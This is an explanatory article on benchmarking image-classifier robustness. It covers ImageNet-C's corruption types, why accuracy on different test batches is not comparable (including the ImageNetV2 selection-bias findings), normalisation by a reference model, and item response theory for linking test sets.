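# Benchmarking Image Classifier Robustness on Shared Corruption Test Sets

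## What corruption robustness is and how it is tested

Corruption robustness is the ability of an image classifier to keep naming objects correctly when ordinary problems such as poor focus, falling snow or heavy compression degrade the image. An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are deep neural networks, which learn from a large collection of labelled photographs. For a new image, they compute a score for every label on the list and return the label with the highest score.

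The usual measure of failure is top-1 error, the share of test images for which the model's highest-scoring label is wrong. Top-5 error is more lenient: it is the share for which the true label is not among the model's five highest-scoring labels. Dodge and Karam (2016) explain in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* that researchers often report top-5 error as well because some photographs show several objects, while the label typically names only the dominant one. Corruption benchmarks mostly use top-1 error.

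### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Most of this work is based on ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs, and particularly on the subset used from 2010 in an annual recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation (50 per class) and 100,000 for testing. Each image has exactly one true label. The classes include 120 dog breeds, and confusing two breeds is penalized the same as mistaking a dog for a truck.

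The contest's organisers did not release the test labels, so other researchers generally measure error on the 50,000 validation images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the widely used VGG networks, does this in most of its experiments. The validation set is therefore in effect the public test set, and ImageNet-C, the corrupted version, is made from it. Some of its labels are wrong, so a model can be marked wrong even when it names the object correctly. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found 5 mislabelled, but later estimates put the share of wrong labels in the validation set above 6%.

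CIFAR-10 is much smaller. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck. 50,000 images are for training and 10,000 are for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Researchers like it because experiments on it run quickly.

### Three kinds of robustness

A corruption is a change to an image, made without reference to the model under test and meant to leave the correct label unchanged. Even a small corruption can change a classifier's answer. Dodge and Karam gave a VGG-16 network a photograph that it correctly labelled "Persian cat". After a small amount of Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, the network labelled the photograph "toy poodle". With random noise, it answered "chow-chow". JPEG compression and lower contrast left the answer correct.

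Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true label and $\mathcal{D}$ for the population from which images and labels come. Ordinary accuracy is then $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$, the chance that the model labels a randomly drawn image correctly. Now add a set $C$ of corruptions, where each corruption $c$ turns a clean image into a degraded one. Corruption robustness is

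$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

Corruption robustness is the share of images a model still labels correctly after a corruption, averaged over all the corruptions in a set and weighted by how common each one is. (The printed formula has a misplaced bracket, but this is plainly the meaning.) Suppose the set holds only fog and noise, and a model labels 60% of the foggy images and 40% of the noisy ones correctly. Its corruption robustness is 50% with equal weights, or 55% if fog is three times as common as noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the weights as approximations to real-world frequencies, but their benchmark counts its corruption types equally. In practice, the score is therefore an average over a chosen list of corruptions, and it means very little without that list.

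Adversarial robustness concerns changes that someone designs to make the model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a change added to the pixels, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size and $b$ is a small budget. This is the model's accuracy under the most damaging change that fits the budget. Read literally, the formula has a single $\delta$ serve for every image, because the minimum stands outside the probability. Attackers normally look for a separate $\delta$ for each image, and for that purpose the minimum belongs inside. On either reading the quantity is a worst case, and finding it takes a search aimed at the particular model.

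Since $\delta$ depends on $f$, an attack will generally produce different images for different models. Corruptions are independent of the model, so a tester can make the degraded images once and test every model on the same files.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) follows an industrial standard, DIN SPEC 92001-2, in treating adversarial robustness as a security concern and corruption robustness as a safety concern. Dodge and Karam argued that carefully chosen noise is unlikely to occur in practice, whereas camera, transmission and storage faults are common. This is a good reason to study corruptions, but it is a weaker one where someone could gain from fooling the classifier. In those settings, a good average score on fog and blur is not evidence that the classifier is secure.

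Perturbation robustness, the third kind, leaves the true label out altogether:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\right].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a slight, ordinary change from a set $\mathcal{E}$, such as shifting the image by one pixel. The formula gives the chance that the model's answer stays the same after the change. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that this stability was surprisingly low. When they rescaled an image in small steps, a ResNet-18 network's top answer differed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

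A stable model can still be inaccurate. A model that answers "bottle" to every image has perfect perturbation robustness. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports that a ResNet-152 network answered "bottle" to almost every image under strong noise. The experiment used 16 equally common classes, so a model that always answered "bottle" would be right 6.25% of the time, the same as chance.

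A training method can also improve one kind of robustness without providing another. Adversarial Logit Pairing was designed to defend against adversarial attacks, but other researchers soon found attacks that defeated it. Hendrycks and Dietterich nonetheless found that it lowered the rate of changed answers by 41% on a small-image version of their perturbation test.

### How matters stood before 2019

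By 2018 several groups had shown that networks perform poorly on degraded images, but each group had made its own images, and the set-ups had little in common. Dodge and Karam had followed their 2016 paper with *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), which compared networks with people. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues published *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* in the same year, and the larger study of 2018 extended it.

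| Study | Distortions | Strengths | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam, 2016 | JPEG, JPEG2000, noise, blur, contrast | 9 to 11 levels each | 10,000 ImageNet validation images in 1,000 classes |
| Dodge and Karam, 2017 | Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise | 5 levels each | 200 images of ten dog breeds, plus distorted versions |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2017 | greyscale, contrast, uniform noise, "eidolon" distortions | 8 levels for contrast and for noise, 24 eidolon conditions | 16 broad classes such as dog, car and chair |
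| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | twelve kinds, including rotation and filtering | mostly 8 levels | the same 16 broad classes |

(Eidolon distortions scramble a picture in a way that aims to resemble peripheral vision.)

The studies broadly agreed that people classify distorted images more accurately than neural networks do. When Geirhos and colleagues added a little noise in 2017, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 89.91% to 44.02%, while human observers' accuracy fell only from 80.50% to 75.13%. Dodge and Karam also found that people were much more accurate on blurred and noisy images, even when the networks had further training on the distortion being tested.

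The results were hard to compare, however, because the details of the tests differed. Even "noise" meant different things. Dodge and Karam used Gaussian noise, which in 2016 they added to each colour component separately. In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues used uniform noise, after converting the images to greyscale and reducing them to 30% contrast. Noise strengths also differed. In 2017, Dodge and Karam doubled the maximum noise level from their earlier paper because people in preliminary tests still did well at the old maximum.

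Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard set to prevent what they called "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". If each new paper chooses its own distortions and strengths, an improvement may come from an easier test. Papers may also report only the distortions on which a method does well. Both problems can arise without bad faith. The 2016 results show how the choice of test can determine the conclusion. The networks' accuracy hardly changed as JPEG quality went down from 100 to 20, but it fell sharply with even moderate blur. Someone who tested only JPEG compression would have concluded that the same networks were robust.

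Testing on only one type of corruption can make a method look helpful when it increases error overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich put a noise-removal step in front of a ResNet-50 network, which helped on noisy images. But the step also blurred fine detail in images with other corruptions, and the summary error score over the full set rose from 76.7% to 82.1%.

Results on one type of noise do not reliably carry over to another. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white, and found that its accuracy on uniform noise was at chance level, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. This is probably the best argument for including many corruptions in a test set, but it also suggests that no finite set will cover everything.

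### The procedure on one image

Hendrycks and Dietterich illustrate severity with a picture of a frog at five strengths of impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. The weakest noise changes the picture modestly, and the strongest nearly destroys it. Suppose two models, A and B, both recognise the clean picture, and a tester then records their answers for the five noisy versions. The answers here are invented.

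| Version of the image | True label | Answer of model A | Answer of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | frog | frog | frog |
| Severity 1 | frog | frog | frog |
| Severity 2 | frog | frog | bird |
| Severity 3 | frog | frog | frog |
| Severity 4 | frog | cat | bird |
| Severity 5 | frog | cat | bird |

Model A makes two errors in five (40%) and model B makes three (60%), so A is more robust on this image and this corruption. All wrong answers count equally, so it doesn't matter that A predicts "cat" where B predicts "bird".

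A model can be wrong at severity 2 and right at severity 3, as Model B is here, which is why the same scoring rule has to apply to everyone. In their 2017 study, Dodge and Karam started with the most distorted version of each image and worked down. Once a person or network answered correctly, they counted all the milder versions as correct without showing them. This was a sensible way to spare human subjects a session of 1,200 images. Under that rule, however, both models here would have two errors, so their scores would not differ.

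One frog proves almost nothing, of course. The tester therefore repeats the exercise on every image in the test set. For $N$ images, the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$ is

$$E^f_{s,c}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(c_s(x_i))\neq y_i\big],$$

where $c_s(x_i)$ is the $i$-th image after the corruption at that severity, and the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Hendrycks and Dietterich first measure the error on clean images and then this error for each corruption at each of five severities. With the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C that makes 75 error rates per model, which they condense into a single index, the mean corruption error. With 50,000 images behind each rate, a full run comes to 3.75 million answers on corrupted images.

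Error rates vary considerably between corruptions. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, has a top-1 error of 43.5% on clean images. Its average error over the five severities is 56.5% for brightness changes and 88.6% for Gaussian noise.

The tester needs only the model's answers and the true labels, not its weights, its gradients, or the scores behind each answer. Such a black-box test also works on a commercial service whose owner reveals only the model's answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2017 case in which Hosseini and colleagues used impulse noise to break Google's Cloud Vision service.

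The only condition is that the model's answers come from the same list of classes as the true labels. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes and human observers who chose among 16 broader ones. For each broad class, they added up the network's probabilities for the ImageNet classes it contains, then took the broad class with the largest sum as the network's decision. A tester who sees only the top answer cannot calculate these sums, and the closest substitute is to convert that answer to its broad class, such as "German shepherd" to "dog". The two methods can disagree when a network spreads its probability over many breeds.

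## Why accuracy on different test batches cannot be compared

A model's accuracy depends on both the model and the images used to test it. Here, "test batch" means the full set of those images, not the batches in which a network processes them. When two models are tested on different test batches, the gap between their scores reflects differences in both the models and the images, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

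### A better model with a lower score

Suppose model A labels 90% of lightly corrupted images correctly and 50% of heavily corrupted ones. Model B manages 85% and 40%, so A is better on both kinds. One laboratory tests A on a batch in which 20% of the images are lightly corrupted. Another tests B on a batch in which 80% are. Their results are

$$\text{A: } 0.2\times 90 + 0.8\times 50 = 58\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.8\times 85 + 0.2\times 40 = 76\%.$$

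B appears to lead by 18 points. On a shared batch, half light and half heavy, A leads by 70% to 62.5%.

| Share of lightly corrupted images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 49% |
| 50% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 82% | 76% |

A leads B by 6 to 9 points in every row. From the top row to the bottom, A's score rises by 24 points and B's by 27, so the choice of batch affects the score several times as much as the choice of model. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

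Testing both classifiers on the same batch makes the comparison fair, but only for that batch. A leads by 5 points on lightly corrupted images and by 10 on heavily corrupted ones, so the size of its overall lead still depends on the mix of the two. If A were better on light corruption and B on heavy, which classifier scored higher overall would also depend on the mix.

If both laboratories publish separate figures for light and heavy corruption, anyone can easily correct the comparison by recomputing the two averages with equal weights. But this works only if the lightly corrupted images are equally hard in both batches, and that is not safe to assume.

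### What else differs between batches

Accuracy depends on the type of corruption as well as its strength. AlexNet, for example, does far worse on noise than on brightness changes, so most models will score lower on a batch with a lot of noise.

The number of classes determines the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes and 0.1% with 1,000. The mix of classes also affects accuracy, since some are easier than others. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the first version of the CIFAR-10 set, 8% of the images were ships instead of 10%. Balancing the classes exactly raised the weaker models' accuracy by around 0.3 points and did not change the best model's score. A larger imbalance could have a larger effect.

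Labelling is a less obvious reason that accuracy differs between batches. Top-1 scoring accepts only one label per image, even when a photograph shows several objects. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) added fuller labels to the new ImageNet test set and found that five randomly chosen models were consistently more accurate on images with a single valid label. A batch with more images of several objects will therefore tend to lower every model's score.

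Finally, photographs of the same class differ in difficulty. The object may be small, half hidden or seen from an odd angle. A tester can count classes and severities but cannot count difficulty in the same way, and the history of the new ImageNet set suggests that difficulty is very hard to control.

### ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues tested whether models would reach the same accuracy on a new test set made by the original recipe. The ImageNet validation images come almost entirely from Flickr, so they searched Flickr for each class by its synonyms. They looked first at photographs from the year after July 2012, when the contest's organisers released the final version of the data, because the earlier period might have few good images left. They also sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might have relied on models trained on ImageNet, which would have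 favoured images that such models already recognise. They collected 208,145 candidates.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and an image's selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. Recht and colleagues included some original validation images in the grids, so the same workers judged old and new photographs side by side.

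For each class, the researchers sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If half of a class's original images were in the top bin, five of the new ones came from that bin. They then checked the set by hand and replaced wrong images and near-duplicates, repeating this for 33 rounds until nothing needed changing. The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images.

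Recht and colleagues found that accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, although a few of the best networks lost slightly less. Sampling error with 10,000 images is only about one point either way.

| Model | Original set | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-A-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
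| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

The ranking stayed much the same, and none of the thirty best models on the original set moved by more than three places. PNASNet leads VGG-19 by 8.7 points on the old images and 10.3 on the new, but comparing PNASNet's score on the new images with VGG-19's on the old ones would put VGG-19 ahead by 2 points. This is the batch-mix example with real models, and with two batches whose makers had tried hard to make them alike.

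One suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the original validation images. In that case, later models should have gained little on new photographs. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Their results on ImageNet lie close to the line

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11\times\text{original accuracy} - 20.2,$$

with both accuracies in per cent, so each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, the slope was 1.69. This counts against the most damaging kind of overfitting. It doesn't exclude a loss from tuning that is about the same for every model, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

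*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original images. The preferred explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. To see how much selection mattered, the researchers made two more ImageNet sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on a set of images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points above it on a set of the ten most often selected images in each class. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy differs between them by up to about 14 points. That is roughly the whole range from the worst to the best convolutional network in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few similarly weak networks.

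### Why accuracy fell

ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original ImageNet in selection frequency, so it is surprising that classifiers score lower on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching caused most of the drop in accuracy.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many workers in general would select an image. If 60% of all workers would select it, at least eight of the ten will do so about one time in six. The Flickr candidates had not been filtered, so they included many mediocre images, while the original images had already passed ImageNet's filter. So when a candidate and an original image both score 0.8, the candidate is more likely to be a mediocre image whose score is too high by chance. Choosing images by their scores therefore produces a harder set, even though each score is an unbiased estimate.

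Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of trick coins that always land heads. After ten flips each, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time, and only more flips will distinguish them from the trick coins.

They also give a simple model of the effect. Let $s$ be the true selection frequency, and suppose that it follows a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution $p_{\text{flickr}}$ among the candidates and a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution $p_1$ among the original images. (Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.) If $n$ workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

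$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{flickr}}(s).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the weights are 71% and 29%, so the new set behaves as if 29% of it came from the unfiltered pool. The second weight shrinks as the number of workers $n$ grows but never reaches zero.

Engstrom and colleagues tested this by collecting new judgements from 40 workers per image, under stricter eligibility requirements. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which had been 2 points ahead in the earlier judgements. Repeating the matching with the original judgements, but using five workers per image instead of ten, widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise in the judgements caused the gap.

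They then estimated what accuracy would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the images by the new 40-worker frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are also noisy, and a standard correction for the remaining bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Modeling the noise explicitly with a statistical model gave a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, selection accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The slope of the line also fell to about 1.01, so the extra gain for better models may have come from the same bias.

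The evidence for a selection bias is strong, because the bias shows up in the old judgements as well as the new ones. Its exact size is less certain, since it depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. Engstrom and colleagues also did not model differences in how strict individual workers are, and they suspect that doing so would explain still more of the gap. The accuracies that Recht and colleagues reported on ImageNetV2 are still correct, and its images are harder for the models. But on new photographs of *equal* difficulty, the models seem to lose perhaps 4 points rather than 12.

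Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to labelling. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, compared with about 16% of the original images. Across 315 models, ordinary top-1 accuracy was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original set. When they accepted any valid label, the drop ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

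This result calls for more caution because the two sets of extra labels came from different relabelling projects. If one project accepted additional labels more readily, that alone would raise scores on its set and close part of the gap. In an earlier hand check of 1,000 images from each set, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones had multiple labels, a far smaller difference. The two explanations may also overlap, since workers may be less likely to select an image that shows the named object among several others, so their shares of the drop can't simply be added together.

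### Dividing by a reference model's error

The simplest remedy is to run both models on the same images. This is impossible if a company has withdrawn one of the models or nobody kept the old test images. A tester who has results for a third model on both batches might then divide each model's error by the third model's error on the same batch, to try to cancel out the difference in difficulty.

In the batch-mix example, suppose the reference model correctly classifies 70% of lightly corrupted images and 20% of heavily corrupted ones. On A's batch, the reference model's error is 70% and A's is 42%, a ratio of 0.60. On B's batch, the reference model's error is 40% and B's is 24%, which is also a ratio of 0.60. Dividing by the reference error removes B's false lead but makes the two models look equal. On the shared half-and-half batch, A has the lower error, with a ratio of 0.55 compared with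 0.68 for B.

The algebra shows why. Let $w_k$ be the share of images of kind $k$ in a batch, $e_k$ the tested model's error on that kind and $r_k$ the reference model's error. Then

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k e_k}{\sum_k w_k r_k}=\sum_k\left(\frac{w_k r_k}{\sum_j w_j r_j}\right)\frac{e_k}{r_k}.$$

The overall ratio is a weighted average of the separate ratios $e_k/r_k$, whose weights still depend on the mix of images. The overall ratio is guaranteed to be the same for every mix only if the tested model's error is the same multiple of the reference model's error on every kind of image. For A, that multiple is 0.33 on light corruption and 0.63 on heavy corruption, so its overall ratio can change with the mix.

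The ImageNetV2 results can be used to test division on real models, with AlexNet, the usual reference in corruption benchmarks, as the divisor. ResNet-152's error is 0.50 times AlexNet's on the original images and 0.59 times on the new ones, so the same network looks considerably worse when the batch changes. Division can even leave two models in the wrong order. DPN-107 gets 0.47 on the original images and PNASNet gets 0.50 on the new ones, although PNASNet is more accurate on both sets. Without division, PNASNet's error looks 37% higher than DPN-107's. Division reduces this to about 6%, which is not enough to correct the order.

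Subtracting the reference model's accuracy works better on these figures. PNASNet is 26.4 points ahead of AlexNet on the old images and 28.2 on the new, while DPN-107 is 23.2 and 24.1 points ahead, so PNASNet ranks above DPN-107 on both. But subtraction can't be a general rule either, because the differences shrink to almost nothing on a batch so easy that every model is nearly perfect, or so degraded that all of them are guessing.

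### Common models and common images

With many reference models, the tester can estimate how scores on one batch correspond to scores on the other. On the line fitted by Recht and colleagues, a score of 67.0% on ImageNetV2 corresponds to about 78.6% on the original set. ResNet-152 scored 67.0% on ImageNetV2 and 78.3% on the original set, but it was one of the models used to fit the line, so its scores only show how well the line fits existing data. The method relies on the new model behaving like the reference models, nearly all of which were convolutional networks trained on the same photographs.

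If the batches for A and B have 2,000 images in common, the tester can also compare the two models on those images alone. In a corruption test, a common image must be the same photograph with the same corruption at the same severity, and it must be processed the same way before it reaches each model. This comparison requires each model's answers to the individual images, which published averages don't include.

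Examiners have long faced this problem when pupils sit different exams. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies their methods to language models and uses the term "anchors" for the shared questions or shared test-takers that put separate tests on one scale. Its anchors are the models themselves, because every model has answered every question, which rarely happens in schools.

### Item response theory

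Item response theory, the examiners' standard tool, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. For image classifiers, let $\theta_i$ be the ability of model $i$, $b_j$ the difficulty of image $j$ and $a_j>0$ the image's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ labels image } j \text{ correctly})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

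When a model's ability equals an image's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of classifying the image correctly. With $a_j=1$, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance on an image of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the recorded right and wrong answers. The calculation uses only the images each model was tested on, so a model gets credit for doing well on hard images even if other models were tested only on easy ones.

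Recht and colleagues used a close relative of this formula to show how ImageNetV2 could lower every score and still preserve the ranking. They supposed that a model of skill $s$ labels an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one above. If difficulty in a batch is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy on the batch is

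$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

With $\sigma=1$, a model of skill 1 gets 76% on a batch of mean difficulty 0 and 64% on one of mean difficulty 0.5. A weaker model of skill 0.6 gets 66% on the easier batch, which is higher than the stronger model's score on the harder one. If we apply the inverse of $\Phi$ to the accuracies, the results on any two such batches lie on a straight line. The real results also fit a line better after this transformation than as plain percentages, although Recht and colleagues offer the skill-and-difficulty model as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

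Item response theory can't link two batches that share no models or images. The formula contains only the difference $\theta_i-b_j$, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty in one batch leaves all the predicted chances unchanged. The data from A's batch fit "A is weak" and "the images are hard" equally well. Software may still rank models across the batches, because it typically starts from assumptions about the average ability or difficulty, but the ranking then comes from those assumptions. A model or image shared between the batches fixes the shift between their scales. If discrimination also varies, the scales can differ in unit size as well as zero point, and linking them requires at least two shared models or images at different levels of ability or difficulty. In practice there should be many more, because those levels are themselves estimates.

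*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulates what happens when test-takers get different questions. In one simulation, eight security products were tested on six kinds of attack, but a third of the combinations were missing and some weak products were tested only on easy attacks. Ranking by average score put the third-best product first and the second-best fifth, and the correlation with the true ranking was 0.81. Item response theory recovered the true order perfectly. In a separate simulation where every system took every test, both methods recovered it perfectly.

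This result is encouraging, but the test was rather easy because Kang generated the data from the same formula that the method then fitted. Kang also required each product to face at least two kinds of attack, and each attack to face at least three products. Those minimums don't guarantee a link, because two groups of models could both meet them with no images in common.

Some evidence also comes from real models. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted an extended version of item response theory to 10% of the model-question pairs in a benchmark of questions with images, then used the results to select 3% of the questions. The ranking of models on those questions had a correlation above 0.84 with the ranking on the full benchmark. This is high for so little data, but not high enough to separate models that perform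 similarly.

*On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks* (Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to 91 image classifiers on ImageNet and also analysed ImageNet-C. On ImageNet, where every model had answered every image, ranking by ability was almost identical to ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. So a tester who already has a shared test set can get almost the same ranking from accuracy alone.

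They also used a version with a "guessing" parameter, a minimum chance of success that even the weakest model has. For images with frost, the parameter's median for the class "cardoon" (a thistle-like plant) was 0.82 at the mildest severity and 0.54 at the harshest. For "pizza" it fell from 0.54 to 0.06. Random choice among 1,000 classes would give 0.001, so the parameter evidently reflects how easy a class is and not just lucky guesses. The differences between classes also show how much the mix of classes in a corrupted batch can affect accuracy.

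The main weakness for corruption testing is that the formula gives each model a single ability, so a model with higher ability has a better chance on *every* image. But a network trained on noisy images may be better than its rivals on noise and worse on blur. Its estimated ability will then depend on how much noise was in its batch, which is the original problem. Ramachandran and colleagues call the assumption of a single ability weak, and their preliminary results fit better with several abilities per model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) takes another approach for language models. It gives every model and every question a position in a common space, and a model does better on questions close to it. Both approaches require estimating more for each model, so the batches need more overlap, and the anchors have to cover every type of corruption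 on which the models might differ.

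## How the shared corrupted test sets are made

When every model is run on the same images, their scores can be compared without correcting for differences between test sets. The usual shared test set for corruption robustness is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, which produced 3.75 million images.

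| Group | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | low light, the uneven arrival of light particles, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, textured windows, a camera that moves sideways or towards the object |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | snowfall, ice on the lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
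| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | lighting conditions, stretched image regions, enlarged low-resolution images, lossy storage |

The grouping is rather loose, since contrast depends on lighting as much as brightness does, but it has no effect on the score.

### How four of the corruptions work

The settings below come from YAMLE, a software library that includes an adapted copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code. This copy replaces the original motion blur, so the examples use other corruptions.

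| Corruption | What the setting controls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of the noise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Defocus blur | radius of the blur disc, in pixels | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Fog | amount of fog | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Pixelation | width and height after shrinking, as a share of the original | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

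For Gaussian noise, the program scales the image's colour values to between 0 and 1, then adds a separate random number to each pixel's red, green and blue values. These numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that depends on the severity. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. At severity 5, about 19% of mid-grey values end up at 0 or 1.

Defocus blur imitates a lens that spreads each point of light into a small disc. The program replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a disc around it. The disc covers 29 pixels at severity 1 and 317 at severity 5. A second setting slightly softens the edge of the disc.

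Fog takes more work. The program draws a cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from the corners of a square. It sets the centre to the average of the corners plus a random offset, then fills in the midpoints of the sides in a similar way. It repeats this on smaller and smaller squares, with smaller and smaller offsets, until every pixel has a fog value $F$ between 0 and 1. If $x$ is the original pixel value, $m$ the brightest value in the image and $a$ the amount of fog, the new value is

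$$x'=(x+aF)\,\frac{m}{m+a}.$$

With $m=1$, differences within the original scene shrink to $1/(1+a)$ of their size, which is 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. Severities 3 and 4 have the same amount of fog and differ only in its texture. At severity 4, another setting makes the random offsets shrink more slowly, which leaves more fine detail in the fog.

Pixelation shrinks the image and enlarges it again without smoothing. At severity 5, the program reduces ImageNet-C images from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56, so each remaining pixel becomes a four-by-four block after enlargement.

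JPEG compression, another digital type, uses quality settings of 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7. Dodge and Karam's networks lost hardly any accuracy at a quality of 20, so severity 1 (quality 25) may be too mild to lower many models' accuracy much. However, a given quality setting does not produce exactly the same compression in all software.

### Random variation, storage and validation types

Hendrycks and Dietterich built random variation into each corruption where they could, because two foggy days look different even if the fog is equally thick. Every foggy image has its own cloud pattern, and the frost program overlays a random section of one of several frost pictures. If all the images had the same fog, a model's score might depend on where the thickest patch was. With 50,000 patterns, these effects largely average out. Some corruptions can't vary in this way. Defocus blur, for example, uses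 the same disc for every image at a given severity.

Randomness also makes the programs produce different images on each run. In the guide to their code, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend testing on the stored files instead of recomputing the corruptions, so that every model gets identical images.

Those files are lightly compressed JPEGs. Hendrycks and Dietterich don't explain this choice, but size is a likely reason, since the raw pixels of 3.75 million images would take up about 564 gigabytes. But compression adds a second, mild corruption to every image, and in an image with Gaussian noise, it may alter the finest grain of the noise. The comparison between models is still fair because they are all tested on the same images, but the results describe performance on noise followed by light compression, not on noise alone.

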